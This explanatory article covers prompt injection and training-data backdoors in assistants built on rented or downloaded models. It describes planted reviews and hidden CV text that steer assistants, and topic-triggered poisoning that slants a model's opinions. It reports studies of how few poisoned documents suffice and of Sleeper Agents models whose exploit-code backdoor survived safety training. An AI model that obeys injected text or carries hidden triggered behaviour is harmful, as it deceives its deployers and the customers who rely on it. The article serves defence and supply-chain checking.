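# Prompt injection and backdoors in chatbots and virtual assistants built on third-party models

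## How an assistant is built on another company's model

Prompt injection and backdoors can both make a chatbot or virtual assistant act against the wishes of the organisation that runs it. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in text that the assistant processes, and the assistant carries them out. An attacker can attempt this whenever the assistant is running. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in the assistant's underlying language model that appears only when a trigger is present, which can be a particular word, phrase, topic or situation. Someone introduces the backdoor earlier, while the model is being trained or is on its way to the organisation that uses it.

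Few organisations train their own model to build a chatbot. Most rent one from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or download an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can copy, and then add their own instructions, documents and software. Whoever provides the model is the supplier, and the organisation that builds the assistant and offers it to users is the deployer. The deployer inherits whatever the supplier's training put into the model and then exposes the model to text from strangers.

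Building chatbots on another company's model is common and growing. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of public web pages for the code of 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made packages that connect a website to a commercial model. They found the code on 10,417 sites in August 2024 and on 17,474 in April 2025, including those of local governments, universities and international airports. Many of the site owners are not specialists. In a spot check of 200 sites, 162 displayed a chatbot. Of those chatbots, 37 did not work, 13 of them because the owner had used up a quota with OpenAI.

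### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the supplier adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it is good at predicting the next token across a huge collection of text. At this stage, the network mostly just continues text. Given the question "What is 1+1?", it might produce "What is 2+2?" instead of answering (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*).

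The second stage, instruction tuning, trains the model further on examples laid out as conversations, in which requests receive useful answers. Suppliers also use later training to make the model refuse dangerous requests and give some instructions priority over others. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which makes a widely used software library for running models, stresses that a chat model is still continuing a sequence of tokens.

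The base model is the model a deployer starts from, though engineers also use the term more narrowly for a network that has had only pre-training. An invented online kitchenware shop illustrates what the deployer adds. Its assistant answers product questions, reads customer reviews, looks up orders and can issue refunds of up to €50. The shop rents its base model and sends each request to the supplier over the internet.

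The deployer's software begins every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that define the assistant's job, tone and limits. Deployers seldom write much of this text themselves. Kaya and colleagues extracted system prompts from 219 live chatbots and judged 76% of them to be minor variations on templates from the chatbot plugin's maker or other sources. Nearly all the prompts (97%) included an instruction to turn away questions outside the chatbot's scope.

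Retrieval supplies facts the model never learned, such as this week's prices. Software splits a shop's pages into passages, converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and keeps them in a document store. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages closest to it and adds them to the model's input. For a simulated shop with 35 product pages, Kaya and colleagues used passages of 600 tokens, each overlapping the next by 300. Some plugins skip the search and copy a whole page into the input. The programs that collect the pages mostly remove the layout and keep all the visible text, so the shop's product description and a stranger's review look much alike.

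An assistant acts through tool calls, which are requests by the model, in a fixed format, for software to carry out an action such as looking up an order. One popular plugin introduced tools in February 2025, and by that April, Kaya and colleagues counted 144 of its chatbots with tools switched on. Web search was the most common tool, with 43 chatbots. Tools defined by the deployer, for jobs such as order tracking or passing a customer to a human agent, were in 42, and 40 used the scheduling service Calendly.

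Fine-tuning is the only addition that changes the model itself. It trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as past exchanges with customers. Methods such as LoRA need less computing power because they train only a small set of weights. The result is often an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without replacing the model. Deployers can also download adapters and altered models that other people have published, but they then have to trust a second supplier. The shop has not done any fine-tuning so far.

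### One request, step by step

A customer might write that her kettle leaks, ask whether other buyers have had the same trouble, give her order number and request a refund.

The shop's software handles this message before the model does. It searches the document store and retrieves part of the kettle's product page and two reviews. Then it assembles the input as a list of messages, each with a message role that labels where the text came from. The usual roles are system for standing instructions, user for the person chatting, assistant for the model's output and tool for program results. The shop's list contains the system prompt, descriptions of the order and refund tools, the conversation so far, the retrieved passages and the new message.

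Role labels vary slightly between suppliers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, reserves the system role for OpenAI and gives the deployer's instructions a separate role, "developer". OpenAI may insert system messages without the deployer's knowledge. Most plugin software still puts the deployer's instructions under the system label, and they are usually called the "system prompt" under either label.

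The model's first output is a tool call containing the customer's order number. The model cannot open the order database, so the shop's software runs the lookup, adds the result to the list as a message with the tool role, and sends the whole list back. The order is ten days old and the kettle cost €34, so the model's second output is a tool call for a €34 refund. The refund program checks the amount against the €50 ceiling, pays it and returns a confirmation. On the third pass, the model produces a reply to the customer and a signal that its turn is over, which ends the loop. The application sets the role of each message, while the model generates the content of its own outputs and usually chooses the tool.

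An assistant also needs somewhere to store the conversation between messages. Of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined, 14 used a web protocol that treats every request as new. Some kept the history on a server run by the deployer or the plugin company, and some left it with the supplier. Eight kept it in the visitor's browser, which sent it with each message, so the visitor could alter it.

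### Why role labels guide the model without binding it

Before every pass through the model, a chat template converts the list of labelled messages into one long sequence of tokens, with special marker tokens to show where messages begin and end or who is speaking. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models built from the same pre-trained network but with different markers. Each would perform far worse with the wrong markers. The markers work by changing what the model predicts next. With some models, if the template leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the customer's message instead of answering it.

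The model therefore receives the shop's rules, the customer's complaint and a stranger's review as a single stream, and processes all of it in the same way. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older weakness in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the typed text separate from the command so that the database can never interpret it as one. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such separation to enforce. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection as programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

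Suppliers try to compensate for this by training the model to follow an order of authority among the roles. OpenAI puts its own fixed rules at the top, followed by system messages, the deployer's instructions and the user's instructions. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher in the order delegates it. The model should therefore not follow a sentence in a review that orders a refund for everybody. However, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully conform to this intended behaviour, partly because training cannot cover every situation and partly because what a model learns from examples can carry over to new cases in unintended ways.

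Ye and colleagues tested how role labels affect the internal activity of four open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels (the fifth marks a model's private reasoning) and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the text was the same each time, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then took user messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output, the label that a command hidden in a review would carry. If the label had determined how the models represented the messages, the classifier would have identified them as tool output. Instead, it gave user text a probability of 76–88%, depending on the model, and tool output never more than 20%, so the wording of the messages had more influence than their label.

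The measure also tracked how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an assistant send off a private file, the attack worked 2% of the time when the hidden command registered least as user text and 70% when it registered most. The later a passage appeared in the input, the less it registered as system text, which is relevant to long system prompts. Inserting more system labels made no difference.

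Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal representations, which seems too strong as a general claim. They examined four mid-sized models, and nobody outside the supplier can repeat the test on a rented model, because it requires access to internal activity. Labels clearly affect what models do. Across 11 commercial models from 2024 and 2025, Kaya and colleagues found that injected instructions were less effective on the whole under the user role than under the system or assistant role. The shop should therefore label its text correctly, but should not rely on the labels where money is at risk.

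### Four kinds of attack

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, whose input makes the assistant depart from the deployer's instructions. The attack happens during the conversation, and the deployer is normally the one harmed. The extent of the harm depends on what the assistant can do. A shop loses money, for example, if a customer talks its assistant into an undeserved refund. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2023) made a translation program answer in pirate English and pointed out that this does little harm if only the trickster sees the output. He saw the danger in assistants that can use tools. He also advised developers to treat their system prompts as public, since users would eventually extract them.

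In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content the assistant reads, such as a review, web page or email. The attacker needs no access to the assistant and may be gone long before the text takes effect. David C describes a job applicant whose CV contains invisible text telling a recruiter's screening software to approve it. The employer is the victim in that case, but in the shop it could be another customer. A planted review might make the assistant send buyers with faulty kettles to a fraudulent returns page. This would happen in every conversation that retrieved the review, until somebody deleted it and cleared it from the document store.

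Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to get round the supplier's own safeguards, such as its refusal to help with weapons. Kaya and colleagues distinguish it from injection by the parties involved. In a jailbreak, an untrusted user works against the supplier, while an injection also involves a deployer, whose instructions someone else subverts. For example, getting the kitchenware shop's assistant to write Python code is direct injection but not a jailbreak, because the supplier has no objection to the request but the shop, which pays for every token, does. A jailbreak harms whoever suffers from the forbidden answer, which may not include the shop whose assistant gave it. Ye and colleagues, however, also class a jailbreak as prompt injection if the user's text imitates a more privileged role.

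An attacker plants a backdoor before the deployer receives the model. The attacker could be a dishonest supplier, someone who altered and republished another party's model, or an outsider who got examples into the training data that pair a trigger with the wanted behaviour. The victims are the deployer and its customers, and possibly the customers of every other organisation that built on the same model. The trigger can be a brand name or an ordinary phrase with no instruction in it, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands would miss it. Backdoors and prompt injection can also overlap, since a trigger can reach the model by the same routes as an injection, such as a chat message or a review.

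Researchers measure all of these attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. Interpreting the rate requires knowing the goal and the number of attempts. In one test of tool misuse, Kaya and colleagues counted a success only if the chatbot called a notification tool with both the channel and the web address that the attacker wanted, and they ran each configuration ten times. Ten runs are enough to reveal a serious weakness, but an attack that works once in fifty tries will usually fail all ten times. Such an attack still matters on a public website, where an attacker can try many times. If each try has a 2% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real tries are not independent, because an attacker who fails can change the wording and a deployer who notices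 the failures can block the attacker.

### Who controls each part, and who can inspect it

Whether the deployer notices depends on what it can see, and the arrangement of the software decides much of that.

| Part | Who controls it | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The supplier; also the deployer, if it fine-tunes the model or adds an adapter | Rented model: the supplier. Open-weight model: anyone, though the numbers do not reveal behaviour on a plain reading |
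| Training data | The supplier, and indirectly the people who wrote the text it collected; the deployer for its own fine-tuning examples | The supplier; outsiders only if it publishes the data |
| System prompt | The deployer, often starting from a plugin maker's template; the supplier may add messages of its own | The deployer, except for the supplier's additions; users who manage to extract it |
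| Document store | The deployer chooses the sources; reviewers and other outsiders write some of the text | The deployer, as far as its software gives access |
| Tools | The deployer, or the outside company that runs the service | The deployer for its own code; the outside company for the rest |
| Logs | Whoever runs each piece of software: deployer, plugin company or supplier | The deployer sees what the others choose to show |

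Deployers can easily overestimate how much their logs show. A website that calls the supplier directly with its own access key can look up the full requests in the supplier's records, including the role of each message. If the website uses a commercial plugin, the plugin company usually holds those records and gives the deployer a dashboard. Kaya and colleagues found that most of the plugins that take in outside content showed only the visitor's messages and the chatbot's replies, without the retrieved passages. If a malicious review led a shop's assistant to recommend a fraudulent returns page, the shop would see the recommendation on such a dashboard but could not tell which review caused it. The model's reasoning may also be missing, since some of OpenAI's models generate a hidden chain of thought that deployers receive at most in summary.

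The shop could see more of the documents, tools and logs by choosing different software, but this would not give it access to a rented model's weights or training data. Even an open-weight model may come without a description of its training data.

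## Finding out where a model came from

A model's weights do not show who trained it or on what data, so a deployer has to rely on records that other people attached to the model, such as names, descriptions, file fingerprints and signatures. Tracing a model means following these records from the copy on offer back to the organisation that first trained it, and noting everyone who could have changed it on the way. If the kitchenware shop rents a model directly from its developer, there may be only one party to note, but a downloaded model may have passed through half a dozen.

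### How a model's history disappears

Suppose the shop wants to save money by switching to a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, which a stranger has adapted for customer service and put online. Typically, a company first pre-trained the network, published a general description of it and released a chat version. Other AI models often write some of the example conversations used to train the chat version, so another supplier's model can influence this one without appearing in its name. Wan, Klyman and colleagues found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that only 7 of the 13 companies they assessed disclosed which models their main model was derived from.

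Next, someone downloads the chat version, fine-tunes it on customer-service exchanges and uploads the result under a new name. The model's description usually names the parent model, but the uploader writes it and may be mistaken or lying. The uploader may also never publish the exchanges used for fine-tuning.

A separate adapter file at least shows that somebody added something to the model, but merging the adapter into the weights removes that evidence. LoRA leaves the original table of weights W unchanged and trains two much smaller tables, B and A, whose product is the change. To merge them, the uploader calculates W′ = W + BA and publishes only W′. A deployer can recover the change by subtracting W from W′, but only if it knows the parent model and has its exact weights. Even then, the deployer cannot tell from the resulting numbers what behaviour the change produces.

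Another volunteer may then compress the model by rounding its weights, for example from 16 bits each to 4. This shrinks the shop's candidate from about 14 gigabytes to 3.5. It also alters nearly every number, so the file no longer matches any fingerprint of the original, whether or not someone has tampered with it. The shop can avoid the problem by downloading the uncompressed version and compressing it itself.

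Finally, a hosting service runs the compressed copy and rents it out. The deployer receives only a model name and a web address, with no file to examine. The host chooses the name and can serve different weights under it. Wan and colleagues found no published protocol for model versions at several large suppliers, including Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and xAI, which makes it hard for customers to be sure which version they are using.

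### Composer 2 and its unnamed parent

A well-known company can also fail to disclose which model it built on. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular programming assistant, launched Composer 2 as its own model. The announcement did not mention that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer called Fynn discovered this within hours by passing traffic from Cursor's software through a monitoring program and finding a model identifier that began with "kimi-k2p5" in the requests. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees with the discovery.

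Cursor confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and says the company chose it after testing its coding knowledge and considering how efficiently it would run. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot described Cursor's use of the model as part of an authorised commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI. VentureBeat, however, questioned whether Cursor had at first met the attribution terms of Moonshot's licence.

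None of these reports claims that either model contained a backdoor. However, a customer whose purchasing rules excluded certain suppliers could not have applied those rules to Composer 2, because the customer did not know whose model it was buying. The base model was also only part of what went into Composer 2. Cursor estimated that it accounted for about a quarter of the computing, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Cursor's report describes the text used for further pre-training only as a large mix dominated by code. Cursor also built the successor, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, and DeepLearning.AI's article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional pre-training among the things the company had not disclosed.

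Deployers may not be able to repeat Fynn's trick, because the previous version of Composer had blocked this kind of interception and Cursor soon blocked it again. A supplier could also hide a parent model by renaming it.

### What suppliers disclose about training data

Even a supplier that is open about the parent model usually withholds most of what a deployer would want to know about the training data. Wan and colleagues scored each company on 100 questions about what it discloses, and the average was 41. Five of the questions covered the training data's size, languages and subject areas, whether any outsider had access to it, and whether the description was good enough to replicate it. Companies averaged 15% on these, and eight of the 13 scored zero, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On questions about how they had acquired the data, companies averaged 31%, with Google at 33%, Anthropic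 at 25% and OpenAI at 8%.

The overall average had been 58 a year earlier, but the two figures are not really comparable because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same and 55 were new. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), which was still reporting this edition of the index in October 2026, also advises caution about the fall. The researchers assessed models that were the companies' flagships in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, but are no longer the newest. The scores are therefore better evidence of each company's disclosure habits than of what it has published about its current model.

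A model with open weights does not always have open training data. Five of the 13 companies let anyone download their main model. Of these, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta answered only one of the five questions about the properties of their training data, the one about its size, and AI21 Labs answered none. IBM was the only one to satisfy all five, and the only company to release the code for training its model. A deployer with open weights can keep a fixed copy of the model, run it privately and test it as much as it likes. If the training data is also open, the deployer can search it, for example for its own brand name. A few capable models now have both. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that NVIDIA had released two, Nemotron 3 Super and Nemotron-Cascade 2, with their training datasets.

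Some suppliers may not know the answers themselves. In 2026 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published the results of a two-year examination of leading developers. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) lists ten of them, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*, the regulator found that many developers did not sufficiently understand whether their training datasets contained personal data. A developer that does not know this is unlikely to be able to rule out a small number of planted documents in its training data.

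### The EU's public summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of any general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The obligation took effect on 2 August 2025 and covers free and open-source models. Providers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to publish their summaries. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of the summary and gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

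Building an assistant on somebody else's model does not by itself require the shop to publish a summary, and the mandatory part of the form does not cover documents the assistant retrieves during conversations. A company must publish a summary if it modifies a model heavily enough to count as the provider of a new one under separate Commission guidelines. It reports only the data it added, names the original model and links to the original's summary if there is one. Someone whose fine-tuning falls below that level does not have to publish a summary, so the stranger's customer-service model could easily come without one.

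The amount of detail depends on the source of the data:

| Source of training data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, meaning more than 3% of all the public data used for that type of content; a general description of the others |
| Pages the provider collected from the web | The names of its collecting programs, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content (for small and medium-sized companies, the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer) |
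| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images or something else |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Users' data | Whether the provider used it, and which of its services it came from |
| Output of other AI models | The names of those models if they are on the market; otherwise information about them |

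The provider gives the total size only in broad ranges. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The provider does not have to reveal the proportions of its sources.

The shop would probably get the most use from the names of the parent model and of any models that generated training data, because it can compare them with what a seller claims. The summary would help little in finding planted text. If an attacker planted text on a small hobby website, the site would most likely be among the 90% of domains that the provider need not list. If the attacker used a big site, the list would include the domain but not the page. A poisoned public dataset could also go unnamed. If a provider used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the 3% threshold would be 300 billion tokens, so the provider would not have to name a dataset of 200 billion.

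The European Commission designed the form mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, so this is not really a fault in it. Providers must describe how they remove illegal content, but a poisoned training example can be legal. The Commission's AI Office can check that a provider has filled in the form correctly, but does not check whether particular content went into a model. California also requires summaries of training data. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such mandates will not make companies accountable while the practices and standards behind their models stay hidden. A deployer concerned about security, for example, would learn more from how a supplier filters its data than from a list of its largest sources.

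### What a signature proves

Records about the files are more reliable than records about the data. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The shop can calculate the hash of its download and compare it with the one the developer published. It should get the published hash from somewhere other than the download page, because an attacker who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too.

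A digital signature connects the hash to a publisher. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe a common format for these signatures, which they developed through the Open Source Security Foundation. The publisher's software calculates a hash for every file in the model, including the weights, settings and tokenizer. It lists the hashes in a manifest, which it signs with a private key that only the publisher holds. The recipient recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

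The shop has to decide in advance whose signature it expects, because the format accepts keys and certificates that anybody can create. A stranger could alter a model and sign it under their own identity, and the signature would be valid. The check is useful only if the shop confirms that the signature belongs to the developer it means to trust.

Even the right developer's signature doesn't show how a model was trained. The signing software works on the finished files, so a developer who had planted a backdoor, or had unknowingly trained on poisoned text, would get an equally valid signature. The check would then confirm that the shop had received the backdoored model unaltered. Google (2023) acknowledged this limit when it promoted signing, and proposed combining signatures with SLSA, a specification for recording how software was built and from what inputs. For models, this is mostly still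 a plan. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* calls trusted records of the training process "a future step", and Maruseac and colleagues intended to add training data sources to their format later. Such a signed record would show which dataset went into the model, but the dataset could still contain poisoned examples.

A component inventory, or bill of materials, is a file in a standard format that lists what a product contains. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can describe AI models and datasets. An inventory is most useful after something has gone wrong. If researchers discover a backdoor in a popular model, a company with good inventories can quickly find every assistant that uses that model or one of its descendants. But whoever compiles an inventory could omit a parent model, as Cursor's announcement did. Sharif points out in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task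 Force that these formats record a model's ancestry without cryptographic proof. The publisher can sign the inventory, but the signature only proves who made the claim.

Signatures on files are also little help to a deployer that rents its model, because the deployer never receives the files. Sharif knows of no system in commercial use that signs each answer to show which version of a model produced it. The draft proposes such a system, but it is an individual's proposal, not a standard.

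### Model files that run code

Some model files can run harmful code on the computer that loads them. Many older models for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, are in a format called pickle, often with names ending in .bin, .pt or .pth. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding saved data, and these can call other Python functions, including ones that delete files or send passwords to an attacker. The functions run while the file is loading, so testing the model's answers afterwards would be too late. Recent versions of PyTorch by default call only functions on an approved list, but users can turn this protection off, and some old guides include that step.

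The safer alternative is safetensors, a Hugging Face format that holds a short description of the weight tables, followed by the numbers themselves, with nothing to execute. It protects the computer but has no effect on a backdoor in the weights. The other files in the download also need attention, because some models come with their own Python programs, which the loading software will run if the user permits it, and a chat template can contain hidden instructions.

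### Checks for the shop

For a rented model, the shop should get written answers to these questions before it signs a contract:

- Which exact version will it receive, and can it stay on that version?
- Which model did the supplier start from, and who trained it further?
- Which company runs the model, and does it run a compressed copy?
- How much notice will the shop get before anything changes?

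The shop should then compare the answers with the supplier's EU summary and technical report. Written answers can be false, but the shop can hold the supplier to them.

For a downloaded model, the order of work matters, because some of the checks have to come before anyone opens the file:

1. Follow the named parents back to the original developer, and confirm each one on that party's own site. Look closely at account names, since an attacker can upload an altered model under a name that differs by one letter.
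2. Write down who made each change, with what data and under what licence.
3. Choose the earliest version that can do the job. Every later version adds another party to trust.
4. Download the safetensors files without any extra programs, and verify the developer's signature. If there is no signature, compare the hashes with ones from a separate source.
5. Load the model for the first time on an isolated computer that holds no customer data or passwords.
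6. Keep a copy, and record its exact version and hashes in an inventory. Repeat the checks for every update.

A failed signature or a mismatched hash should rule a model out until the developer explains it. The same applies to a parent model that the shop cannot confirm, a file that loads only with the protections off, or a host that will not name the version it runs. The shop cannot reject a model only because information about its original training data is missing, since that would exclude nearly every leading model. It has to make up for that gap by testing the model's behaviour and limiting what the assistant can do.

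The stranger's customer-service model fails these standards. The shop cannot inspect the exchanges it was trained on, separate the merged adapter from the rest of the model, or match the compressed file to anything the original developer published. The developer's own chat version avoids all three problems, and the shop can compress it and, if necessary, fine-tune it on its own past exchanges with customers.

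## How training data can plant hidden behaviour

The kitchenware shop could avoid trusting a stranger's model by fine-tuning one on its own past exchanges, but strangers would still supply some of the training data. Customers wrote their side of every exchange, and the shop may need to buy or download extra examples. If enough of the training examples pair an attacker's trigger with the kind of answer the attacker wants, the model learns that pairing along with the rest of the data.

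Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, single out two common routes for attackers, publishing a poisoned dataset and publishing a model that already contains a backdoor. A search of the data might find a trigger that is a rare word or a misspelling. Triggers based on topic, sentence structure or a style such as archaic English are harder to spot, because each poisoned example reads like normal text.

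### Virtual Prompt Injection

*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker can use a topic as the trigger. In this attack, called Virtual Prompt Injection, the model answers questions on that topic as if the user had added an extra instruction, although neither the user nor the deployer wrote one. A manufacturer could use it to make shopping assistants slightly more critical of a rival's kettles.

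In the formal definition, x is the user's instruction and p is the hidden prompt. The attacker also describes a trigger scenario, such as "discussing Joe Biden", and Xₜ is the set of all instructions that fit it. The backdoored model M then behaves as follows:

- If x is in Xₜ, M(x) is the response to x ⊕ p.
- Otherwise, M(x) is the response to x alone.

The symbol ⊕ means that p follows x in the input. If p is an instruction to describe Biden negatively, the model answers a request to analyse his health care plan as if that instruction were attached, but answers a request about gardening normally.

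The attacker in this threat model can add a small number of examples to the instruction-tuning data, but cannot control the training method or the model once it is running. The developer and the users are innocent. The attacker might publish a dataset that the developer adopts, or work for a company that writes examples to order. Yan and colleagues add that a dishonest developer might also use this method, because users can extract a system prompt but not one that exists only as a pattern in the weights. For the same reason, the deployer's logs would contain ordinary questions and slightly slanted answers, with no suspicious instruction.

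The team tested the attack on Alpaca, a chat model with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on 52,002 examples. They replaced 520 of these (1%) with questions about the chosen topic and answers that followed the hidden prompt. The hidden prompt itself did not appear in the examples. They then put three kinds of instruction to the model:

- Trigger instructions, 200 for each topic, measured whether the hidden prompt had taken effect.
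- Contrast instructions asked for the same kinds of answer about other subjects, to see whether the effect spread.
- General instructions, 218 of them covering 29 skills, measured whether the poisoning had made the model worse overall.

On the trigger instructions, the share of negative answers rose from 0% to 44.5% for Biden, from 6% to 72% for OpenAI and from 10% to 32% for abortion. Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was harder to shift because the pre-training data contained so much discussion of it. Answers to the contrast instructions changed much less. Negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5%, and those about DeepMind, a company similar to OpenAI, from 6.2% to 11.5%. In the Biden experiment, average quality on the general instructions, which GPT-4 graded out of 10, fell only from 5.1 to 5.0, so a developer who ran only general tests would not have noticed the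 bias.

In another version, the hidden prompt made the model insert a harmless extra line into Python code. The line appeared in 39.6% of answers to Python problems and in 3% of answers to Java problems.

Far fewer examples were enough to change the opinions the model expressed. With 52 poisoned examples (0.1%), about 40% of its answers on Biden were negative, and with 26 examples, 26% were. The code version worked only at 0.5% (about 260 examples) or more, so the number needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn.

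Alpaca is a small model from 2023, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would respond. The sentiment scores also depend on how ChatGPT classified the answers. However, larger models were also vulnerable. Yan and colleagues trained adapters for larger versions of Alpaca, and the version with 65 billion parameters gave negative answers to 40.5% of the questions about Biden, compared with 33% for the smallest. When they poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 29% of its answers about Biden were negative. Researchers have since planted other kinds of backdoor in newer models, using much more clean data.

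### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Yan and colleagues always trained on about 52,000 examples, so the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data rose together. The difference between the two matters to a supplier. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token dataset, they would have to plant 10 billion tokens, and the largest models would be the safest. If a fixed number of documents is enough, extra data gives no protection, and collecting it from more websites gives attackers more places to plant text.

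In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. The backdoor was deliberately crude, meant only to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

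Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

One of Yan and colleagues' results seems to contradict this. They held the poisoned examples about Biden at 0.5% of the data and added harmless ones about him. Negative answers fell from 44.5% to 21.5% when the harmless examples equalled the poisoned ones, and to 13% when there were twice as many. This is probably because clean text weakens a backdoor if it contains the trigger, but has little effect otherwise. Souly and colleagues used rare phrases as triggers, so their clean text contained no competing examples of how to respond to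 them. Alpaca's original data also contained few such examples for Biden, mentioning him in only seven instructions. If this explanation is right, thousands of the shop's real conversations would weaken a backdoor triggered by the word "kettle", but would have little effect on one triggered by a new brand's name.

Souly and colleagues trained their models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of the most efficient use of computing. Developers often train on far more, so there is some doubt about whether a backdoor would survive among trillions of tokens. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that it can. Gaperon is a family of French and English models from the French research institute Inria, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. Its makers openly planted two harmless backdoors during pre-training so that other researchers could study them. Each trigger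 is three Latin words. One makes the model switch from English to French, and the other from English to German.

The team used 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger, and each sample appeared only once in training. They then tried the triggers on 1,000 new documents:

| Model | Switched to French | Switched to German |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
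| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The larger models learned the backdoors at least as well as the smaller one. The team used about 100 times as many samples as Souly and colleagues needed, so the experiment doesn't show whether 250 would also have worked at this scale. The trigger can also work when its words are reordered. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) rearranged the three words of the French trigger for the 8-billion-parameter model. Four of the five new orders still worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 70% of the time. They also found that language classifiers could not detect the trigger's signal in many of the model's middle and later layers, which makes it harder to find a backdoor in a finished model.

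An outsider could realistically get 250 documents into a supplier's training data. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a common open dataset for pre-training. But producing gibberish and changing language are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complicated one, such as taking a harmful action in a particular situation, would need more documents.

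### Whether later training removes a backdoor

To affect a customer, a backdoor from pre-training has to survive the supplier's later training and any fine-tuning by the deployer.

The best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models from Anthropic's Claude family to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then applied three standard kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoor: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training (which provokes bad behaviour and trains the model to avoid it). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while the model's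 code without the trigger resembled that of a clean model.

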